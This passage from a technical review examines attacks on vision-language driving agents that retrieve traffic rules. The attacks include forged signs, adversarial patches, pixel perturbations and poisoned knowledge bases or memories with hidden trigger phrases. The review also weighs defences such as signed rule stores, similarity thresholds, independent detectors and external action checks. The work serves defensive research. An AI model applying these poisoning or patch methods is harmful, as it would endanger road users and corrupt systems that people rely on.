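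Song and colleagues then built an agent that looks for inconsistencies, such as a stop sign that turns into a speed limit sign as the car approaches. With GPT-4, the agent made safe decisions in 86% of attacks. But their attacker can begin only after the agent has seen several genuine frames. A forged sign put up before the car arrives looks the same in every frame, so the agent would have to notice that the sign doesn't suit the road.

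### Altered pictures

Forged signs work because the model can read them. Other attacks alter an image's pixels so that the model interprets it differently from a person. Earlier attacks of this kind often made the model misinterpret the whole scene, in which case an agent may report an error instead of acting. *ADVEDM* (2025) describes a more selective method, which removes or adds one object in the model's perception and is meant to leave the rest unchanged.

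On general photographs, the removal method succeeded in an average of 77% of cases across five VLMs and preserved about 67% of the other content in the models' descriptions. The strongest earlier attack succeeded in 85% of cases but preserved only 11% of the other content. In driving tasks, the selective method succeeded more than 70% of the time. An attacker has to change the digital image that the model receives, which is harder than putting up a poster.

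Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, placed printed patterns on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard in the CARLA simulator, an attack that needs no access to the camera image. Three driving VLMs (Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD) recommended the unsafe action in 73.5 to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3% without the pattern. The errors lasted six to eight frames in a row on average, with half a second between frames, so requiring the same result in several neighbouring frames would not reliably remove them.

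In the bus shelter test, the pattern was meant to make the model miss a pedestrian and describe the road as clear. A retrieved rule to give way to pedestrians wouldn't help much, because it applies only if the model has detected one. The billboard test steered the car towards a concrete barrier, and the three models did slightly worse in that test than at the crossing.

Patterns don't always work this well. In tests by Burbano and colleagues, a pattern covering 5.5% of a landing picture misled the VLM LLaVA-v1.6 in only 10% of cases, and one covering 64% misled it in 40%. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods, so neither gives a general success rate for such patterns.

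Fooling the model also doesn't always cause a dangerous manoeuvre. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) attacked the steering of two learned driving agents, TCP and NEAT, which combine a model with hand-written rules. Even when the researchers replaced the model's chosen direction with a constant left turn, the car stayed in its lane. The attacks on TCP succeeded only after the researchers switched off those rules. NEAT resisted even then, probably because of the controller that turns its decisions into steering.

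### When the search and the model share an encoder

A retriever and a VLM each need an image encoder, the part that turns a picture into embeddings. The VLM uses it to supply its language model with visual information. If both use the same encoder E on a picture I, then

retrieved entry = the entry e with the highest sim(E(I), e)

answer = M(E(I), rule text of the retrieved entry, question)

where M is the language part of the VLM. A change to the picture that makes E(I) resemble a stop sign can affect both lines. The search returns the stop-sign rule, and the model has the impression of a stop sign. The rule then looks like independent confirmation although both results come from the same faulty embedding.

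A VLM and a retriever can easily share an image encoder. Dolphins, for instance, uses a version of CLIP, which is also common in image search. The attack in *ADVEDM* needs access only to this kind of encoder, not to the language model behind it. It changes both the embedding of the whole picture, which a retriever would typically compare, and the embeddings of small areas, which a VLM typically uses. *ADVEDM* didn't test a retriever, so the claim that one attack could mislead both is an inference from how the parts work.

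Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack fools the search 70% of the time and the VLM 70% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are wrong in 49% of cases and exactly one is wrong in 42%. A system that compares the VLM's interpretation of the image with the search results could detect the failures in that 42%. If the two always fail together, both are wrong in 70% of cases and they never disagree, so the comparison detects none of the failures.

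Using a different encoder for the search should make joint failures less common, but it can't guarantee that the failures are independent. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) found that phrases designed to mislead one text-embedding model often misled others too, especially models trained in a similar way. Searching with a crop of the sign may help against patterns on nearby advertisements, because the crop leaves the pattern out. The VLM could then receive the correct rule even when the full frame has misled it. Separate encoders offer no protection if the system searches with the VLM's description of the scene.

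### False entries in the knowledge base

An attacker who can write to an agent's knowledge base can mislead the agent without deceiving its camera. Chen and colleagues added 20 false entries to Agent-Driver's memory of 23,000 driving experiences. The entries recommended a sudden stop and were designed to be retrieved only when the agent's query contained a certain phrase. With the phrase present, all the retrieved examples were false in 78 to 84% of tests, and 55 to 60% of tests ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. Without the phrase, the agent's accuracy barely changed, so routine testing would probably not have exposed the false entries.

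Stores that contain pictures have the same weakness. One attack compared in *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) alters a stored picture until its embedding is close to that of the query picture. In *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), the false entry came first in 88.8% of searches on one set of questions, and the true entry in 8.8%. On average, the false images had embeddings more similar to the query than the genuine ones did, and a no-match threshold can't stop an entry that matches better than the genuine one.

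*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, tests an attack that uses only altered images. For each question, the researchers edited one detail of a relevant photograph so that it supported a false answer, then added the photograph to a store of up to 30,000 others. With the largest stores, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the false answer in 40 to 65% of cases. Even when a model could answer a question correctly without any picture, the altered photograph led it to the false answer 62% of the time.

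Genuine pictures raised the same models' average accuracy from 49% to 84%, so their reliance on retrieved pictures also makes retrieval useful. The rates may be too high for a well-stocked rule base. The researchers counted only edits that an automatic check had judged convincing. The rest of the store consisted of everyday photographs, so the altered picture apparently had no genuine picture of the same subject to compete with. The questions were written, so the study doesn't test searches that start from a camera image.

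*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that add false rules to a system's knowledge base. The system directs simulated military drones, ground vehicles and a robot that guard several gates. It retrieves the three most relevant of its 60 written rules and adds them to the prompt. A single false rule, worded to resemble many kinds of order, reached the prompt for 17 of 20 typed commands. Five false rules took up an average of 2.65 of the three places. The researchers counted a mission as failed whenever a false rule reached the prompt, so these figures don't measure how often the machines acted on one.

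This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how a rule-retrieving agent performs under attack. Apparently no one has published a test of an attack on an agent that uses a camera image to find a rule and then acts on that rule.

The table shows how well the defences in these studies worked.

| Study | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reject queries with unusual wording | Intended harm in 47% of tests |
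| Chen and colleagues | Rephrase every query | Intended harm in 50% of tests |
| Liang and colleagues | Detect forged images | Blocked 3.9% of altered pictures |
| Liang and colleagues | Check an automatic caption of each picture | Blocked 22.8% of altered pictures |
| Liang and colleagues | Retrieve three pictures instead of one | False answers fell from 70.6% to 63.1% |
| Solanki and colleagues | Flag rules with unusual embeddings | Caught all 24 false rules, with no false alarms |

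The caption check did poorly because a short caption describes the main subject and usually omits the altered detail. The perfect result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because each genuine rule in that store belongs to one of three categories, while the false ones mixed the vocabulary of all three. Solanki and colleagues also set one of their two detection limits from the gap between the same genuine and false rules that they used in the test. They leave testing false rules written to resemble a single category for future work.

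### What curation and signed updates change

All these attacks require the attacker to get an entry into the store. Liang and colleagues assume that an attacker can publish a picture where the system will collect it, and Chen and colleagues assume a store that is unverified or run by an outside company. A knowledge base compiled from an official sign manual doesn't collect entries automatically, and Ohio's manual has few enough regulatory signs for people to check every entry. The success rates above therefore don't carry over directly to a curated rule store.

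Attacks on the knowledge base are more relevant to agents that write their own memories, because no editor reviews those memories before the agent uses them. In a case study in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025), one false note that the car should stay below about 45 km/h lowered its target speeds in eight driving scenarios from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. A safety check approved the new speeds because it tested only for physical limits.

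Digital signatures protect entries after an editor has approved them. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the entry, and the car checks that code with a matching public key. If anyone changes a word in transit or in the car's storage, the check fails. Unlike an anomaly detector, the check doesn't depend on whether a false rule looks unusual.

The signature has to cover the whole entry. If it covers only the rule text, an attacker could attach the genuine yield rule to a picture of a stop sign, or replace the stored embedding, and the text would still pass the signature check. If each entry is signed separately, the car also can't detect that an entry is missing or that its set is outdated. The publisher can address this by signing the complete list together with a version number and an expiry date.

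A valid signature shows who approved an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is correct. An editor may make a mistake or act dishonestly, and someone who steals the signing key can sign a false rule that every car will accept. Solanki and colleagues list untrusted operators as one possible source of false rules. Requiring a second person to approve each change would make it harder to add one. Reviewers should also compare photographs with the official drawing, because a change to one detail is easy to miss.

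Signatures also protect only the stored rules. The camera image has no signature, so a forged stop sign at the roadside still leads the agent to a properly signed rule.

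## Checks between a retrieved rule and an action

A rule with a valid signature can still be wrong for the scene, so a system also needs checks that run while the agent is working. Each check can stop an invented sign or a wrong match, but most can also discard a rule the agent needs.

### Deciding whether to use retrieval

Searching only when a detector finds a possible sign avoids retrieving many baseless rules, but it doesn't show whether the model already knows the rule. If it does, the retrieved text can only repeat what the model knows or mislead it. In *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a VLM's internal activity whether retrieval would help. Their method, MMA-RAG, answers general-knowledge questions about photographs using a Google image search. In one example, the search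 returned a similar-looking plant, and the model named the "horehound family" instead of the mint family.

The system runs the VLM once with the photograph and the question, and again with a screenshot of the search results added. A small classifier uses the model's internal activity from both runs to predict whether the answer will be right only with the screenshot, only without it, in both cases or in neither. A cautious setting uses the search results only if the classifier predicts they will correct a wrong answer, while a liberal setting uses them unless it predicts they will make a right answer wrong.

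Across three models and three sets of questions, MMA-RAG was 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points more accurate than always using the search results, though the gain was 0.6 points or less in six of the nine comparisons. The cautious setting did better on common-sense questions, and the liberal one did better on questions about particular species and landmarks. A rule lookup might similarly need the liberal setting abroad and the cautious one at home, where the model is more likely to know the signs.

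MMA-RAG's classifier needs the run with the screenshot, so it can decide whether to use the results only after the search. It therefore saves no search time and adds a run of the VLM. A classifier that read only the run without the screenshot could decide whether to search. Neither version can help when the model is wrong in both runs, for example if it invents a stop sign with or without the rule in its prompt.

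### Setting the no-match threshold

After the search, the system applies a no-match threshold. To set it, engineers need labelled pictures of signs that are in the store, signs that are not, and anything else the detector crops out at junctions without signs. If the search uses whole frames, they also need pictures of ordinary empty streets. They run the search on every picture, record the highest similarity, and count the errors that each possible threshold would cause.

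The made-up figures below extend the earlier example of 1,000 frames, 100 of which have a sign that governs the car's lane. The last three columns show the total errors when each real sign left without a rule counts as much as one, five or 20 baseless rules.

| Threshold | Signs left without a rule | Baseless rules | Total, weight 1 | Total, weight 5 | Total, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
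| 0.70 | 4 | 108 | 112 | 128 | 188 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 95 | 245 |
| 0.90 | 25 | 9 | 34 | 134 | 509 |

Each threshold is the best of the three under one of the weights, so the designer has to decide how bad each error is. A missing rule differs from a missed sign because the model still has the image and may know the rule. The right weight also depends on the model. The planning results in *GeoDrive-Bench* support a strict threshold for InternVL3-8B, which lost more from a wrong rule than it gained from the right one, and a lenient threshold for Qwen3-VL-8B.

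Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can turn such a test into a guarantee. Suppose engineers have n pictures of signs and want the system to reject the right entry for at most a share α of new signs. They record the similarity between each picture and its correct entry, then set

θ = the k-th lowest of these n similarities, where k = α(n + 1), rounded down

With 99 signs and α = 10%, k is 10. If a new sign comes from the same source as the 99, its similarity is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below θ only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the chance of this is 10%.

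Engineers can limit baseless rules in the same way. To keep them to 0.5% of frames without a governing sign, about the level required in the earlier example, they need at least 199 such frames and a threshold above the highest similarity among them. That threshold may be higher than the one that protects real signs. If so, no single value satisfies both limits, and the system could send matches between the two thresholds for a further check.

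*Filtering with Confidence* (2025) explains two limits of such guarantees. The test data and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Neighbouring video frames, a new country, a new camera or an attacker would violate this. The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of signs appear at night, a system could reject 5% of signs by day and 55% at night and still meet an overall limit of 10%. Separate thresholds for day and night would help but require more labelled pictures.

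Conformal methods have worked on retrieved text. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) reports removing 25 to 55% of the retrieved passages while still meeting the target for keeping relevant ones. But *CAS* (2026) does not suit a junction without a sign. It converts search scores into probabilities that add up to 1, then adds documents until their total probability passes a calibrated limit. When no document stands out, it returns more documents instead of none. A rule lookup needs a limit on the similarity itself, so that it can return nothing.

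A threshold takes almost no time to apply, but it can't reject a sign that matches perfectly and belongs to another lane.

### Confirming the sign and its lane

A separate detector can check whether the sign exists before the rule enters the prompt. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that supervises driving models in simulation, can compare camera-based detections with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. It flags detected objects with too few LiDAR returns and solid objects that the detector missed. A VLM can then review the marked image and answer "keep", "drop" or "uncertain". The system doesn't treat invalid LiDAR data as evidence that an object is absent. For a traffic sign, LiDAR could show a board at the roadside but not what is on it, so an advertisement would pass the check.

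A separate classifier can identify the sign so that the VLM doesn't choose its category. In a field experiment with 34 signs, Zhao and colleagues used their fine-tuned version of CLIP to identify each sign and a VLM to write the rule. The VLM could still hallucinate the rule in this setup. Retrieving the rule text by the sign's category would remove that risk.

The sign or light must also govern the car's lane. TLS-Assist takes a majority vote among visible traffic lights without checking this, so it can follow a signal meant for other traffic. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes questions about which lane a given sign or light controls, so engineers can test this step separately. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) notes that the OpenLane-V2 dataset links signs to lanes but gives each sign only a category, while the MapDR dataset also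 covers the detailed driving rules on the signs. Those rules matter when a sign has different instructions for different lanes.

### Why asking the same model again is weak evidence

An agent can confirm a sign with fewer resources by asking the VLM a second question. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering*, Kumar (2026) gave a small VLM frames from an animated film and asked whether each frame supported a given claim. The model accepted all 40 claims, including one about a blue car when the frame contained no car. The reasons it gave mostly restated the claim.

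Kumar then had the VLM describe each frame without seeing the claim, and used a small classifier to judge whether the claim followed from the description. This check took 0.58 seconds per claim. It flagged 11 of the 14 claims made in reply to questions with false premises and none of the 19 made in reply to factual questions. In seven of the 11 cases, the description neither supported nor contradicted the claim. A description of a street could easily leave out a distant sign, so the same check would reject some claims about real signs. The test used one film and one VLM with 2 billion parameters.

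Hiding a model's first answer from it doesn't make its second answer independent, because whatever led it to misread the image is still there. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six VLMs on questions about medical images. As checkers, the models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if it had produced the answer itself. When the models answered a question again without seeing their first wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it.

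The models may accept wrong answers at a different rate on road images. In a smaller comparison, their rate was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones. But at the medical rate, such a check can add little. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and the check accepts 90% of true claims (an assumed figure) and 71% of false ones (the medical figure). If the check accepts the claim, the probability that it is true is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.71), or 56%. For an independent detector that reports a sign in 95% of cases where one is present and 5% of cases where none is, the same calculation gives 95%.

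Repeating the check may not help. *When to Rethink* (2026) found that rewording the checking prompt alone clearly changed the results, and that extra checking questions written by the same model can spread its errors.

A narrow question about a visible detail works somewhat better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify the smallest visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then measured that difference in a new run that included neither answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. At the junction, such a question might be "What shape is the board on the right, and what is written on it? If there is no board, say so." This wording doesn't suggest a stop sign, and a program can compare the answer with the entry.

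### When passages or descriptions disagree

Even when the sign is confirmed, the retrieved rule may contradict what the model learned in training. *CC-VQA* (Hong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the VLM write out its own answer and background knowledge and compare them with the retrieved passages. For each text, the model identifies the visible features that support that text's conclusion. It then summarises where the texts disagree and which details in the image, such as a mushroom's stem, could resolve the disagreement. The method also gives less weight to sentences that have little to do with the question.

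On 10,000 encyclopedic questions, ordinary retrieval turned 16.82% of answers from wrong to right and 10.53% from right to wrong. With the new method, these shares were 18.63% and 7.69%. Accuracy rose from 41.4% to 45.0%, and comparing visible features accounted for about half of the gain. Even when the researchers ensured that the retrieved passages included the correct one, accuracy was only 66.5%, so the model often failed to use the right text.

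With three retrieved passages, the procedure needs about seven extra model calls, which is slow for a moving car. It also can't help if the passage and the model share an error. If the agent wrongly believes there is a stop sign and the search returns the stop-sign rule, there is no conflict to resolve.

*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* looks for disagreement between descriptions of the same scene. Three VLMs together write ten captions, and the system computes an embedding mᵢ for each. The method finds the few patterns that explain at least 95% of the variation in these embeddings and uses only those patterns to rebuild each one as rᵢ. A caption's score is

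hᵢ = ‖mᵢ − rᵢ‖

A high score means that the caption contains something the others lack, so the system picks the caption with the lowest score.

On 300 driving images, 87% of the captions picked this way contained no hallucinations. When one model wrote all ten captions, the figure was 73 to 81%, only 1 to 7 points higher than without selection. Using different models helped more than asking one model repeatedly. When the models debated and revised their captions, 79 to 82% were free of hallucinations, and the process took 1.7 to 2.6 seconds per scene, compared with 0.84 seconds for the low-rank method. The researchers used small models and shrunken images to provoke errors, so the percentages don't apply to current systems in normal use.

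This selection could improve a search that starts from a description. But if all the models invent the same stop sign, their captions agree and the method can't detect the error. It could also reject the only caption that mentions a small, real sign. The prompt asked about vehicles, pedestrians and road layout but didn't mention signs, so we can infer little about signs from the 87%.

### Citing the entry and checking the action

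Before the agent acts, the system can require the model to name the rule entry it used, the place in the image where the sign appears, and the chosen action. An ordinary program then checks, in almost no time, that the search returned that entry, that the detector found a sign at that place, and that the entry permits the action. At a yield sign, for example, the program would reject an answer that cites the correct entry but keeps the car's speed while another vehicle approaches, provided that the program also receives that vehicle's position.

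A correct citation doesn't show that the retrieved rule applies to the scene. In Kumar's test, the search often found the wrong part of the film for questions about its beginning or end. The check flagged only one of the seven resulting claims, because the others were true of the frames they cited. Similarly, an agent could accurately cite a stop-sign rule that the search should not have returned.

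The check on the action has to run outside the model, since the web agent described earlier often ignored the list of actions in its prompt. In *AutoAgent0*, a driving model proposes paths and a program with fixed rules scores each one. If the program rejects them all, a VLM chooses from a list of up to 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward or changing lane. The system rejects any manoeuvre that isn't on the list. Otherwise, it calculates a path for the manoeuvre and scores it. If the path fails, the system sends the VLM the reason and it can choose again, but if nothing passes, the car brakes.

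In simplified form, a path's score is

score = G × (5T + 5P + 2L) / 12

G is 0 if the program predicts a collision or the path leaves the road, and 1 otherwise. T is 1 if the path keeps enough time between the car and other road users. P measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 1 if the path ends near the centre of a lane. A path needs a score of at least 0.43.

These rules cover safe movement but not traffic law. A car that stops at an empty junction makes no progress, so P is 0, but if every other term has its full value, the car scores 7/12, or about 0.58, and the stop passes. To detect a breach of a particular rule, the program would also need the permitted actions from the retrieved entry.

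### Why stopping is not always the safe fallback

Braking seems the natural choice when a check fails. The table shows how one driving model performed on 200 simulated routes as the researchers added the parts of *AutoAgent0*. Each row includes the parts above it.

| Parts added | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Scoring program, with braking as the fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
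| Better information about the scene | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| VLM that chooses a manoeuvre | 83.4% | 0.145 |

With the scoring program and braking alone, collisions fell by almost four fifths, but fewer routes succeeded because the car could only brake when the program rejected a path. Letting the VLM choose a manoeuvre got more cars to their destination but led to some additional collisions. In a separate test on 34 routes, raising the required score from 0.43 to 0.84 eliminated collisions but increased the number of routes that ran out of time from two to 12.

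On a real road, stopping can be dangerous, for instance on a motorway or a level crossing, so the fallback has to depend on the place. When approaching a junction, the agent could slow down enough to be able to stop, take new images as any sign grows larger, and decide again. Waiting helps only if the agent keeps reassessing the scene. In one simulated run, GPT-6 Astra misjudged the movement of a vehicle blocking the road, but it braked and waited, then recognised the blockage and drove around it.

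The VLM's response time is a serious limit. Scoring one path took about 12 milliseconds, but a typical request to GPT-6 Astra took 4.4 seconds. The simulator paused during these requests, so the results don't show that the system could react in time on a real road. A car would need the fast checks and the brakes to work without waiting for the VLM.

### The junction with no sign

Suppose a car passes 1,000 junctions with no sign, and the detector correctly finds nothing at 980 of them, so no search runs there. The wording of the question may still lead the agent to invent a stop sign, but the agent has no retrieved entry or detected sign to cite. The citation check rejects the answer, and the car slows down and looks again.

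The agent then needs the rule for junctions without signs, which in many places is to give way to traffic from the right. A search by picture can't find this rule because no sign represents it. The system has to retrieve it using the car's location and the layout of the junction.

At the other 20 junctions, the detector picks out something that looks like a sign, such as a red advertising board. If the threshold accepts 40% of these objects, as in the earlier example, eight stop-sign rules remain. Asking the VLM about each object's shape and text might remove six of the eight. But if the VLM repeats the search's mistake as often as the medical models repeated their own, about six rules would remain instead of two.

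The same checks also remove correct rules. If the detector finds 95 of 100 real signs, and the threshold and the second question each keep 90% of the signs that reach them, only about 77 get a rule. A check is therefore worth adding only if it removes enough wrong rules to justify losing the correct ones.

If a real stop sign faces a side road and the system assigns it to the car's lane, the car will stop needlessly even though the detector, the search and the citation are all correct. Only a check of which lane the sign applies to can catch this error.

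The agent might also stop without mentioning a sign. GPT-4.1 tended to stop when it lacked information, and ORION's stated reasons had little effect on its path. A citation check would miss such a stop because there is no citation to reject, and a list of permitted actions would allow it because any sensible list includes stopping. A timer could flag a car standing at an empty junction for no stated reason, but only after the driver behind had already had to brake.
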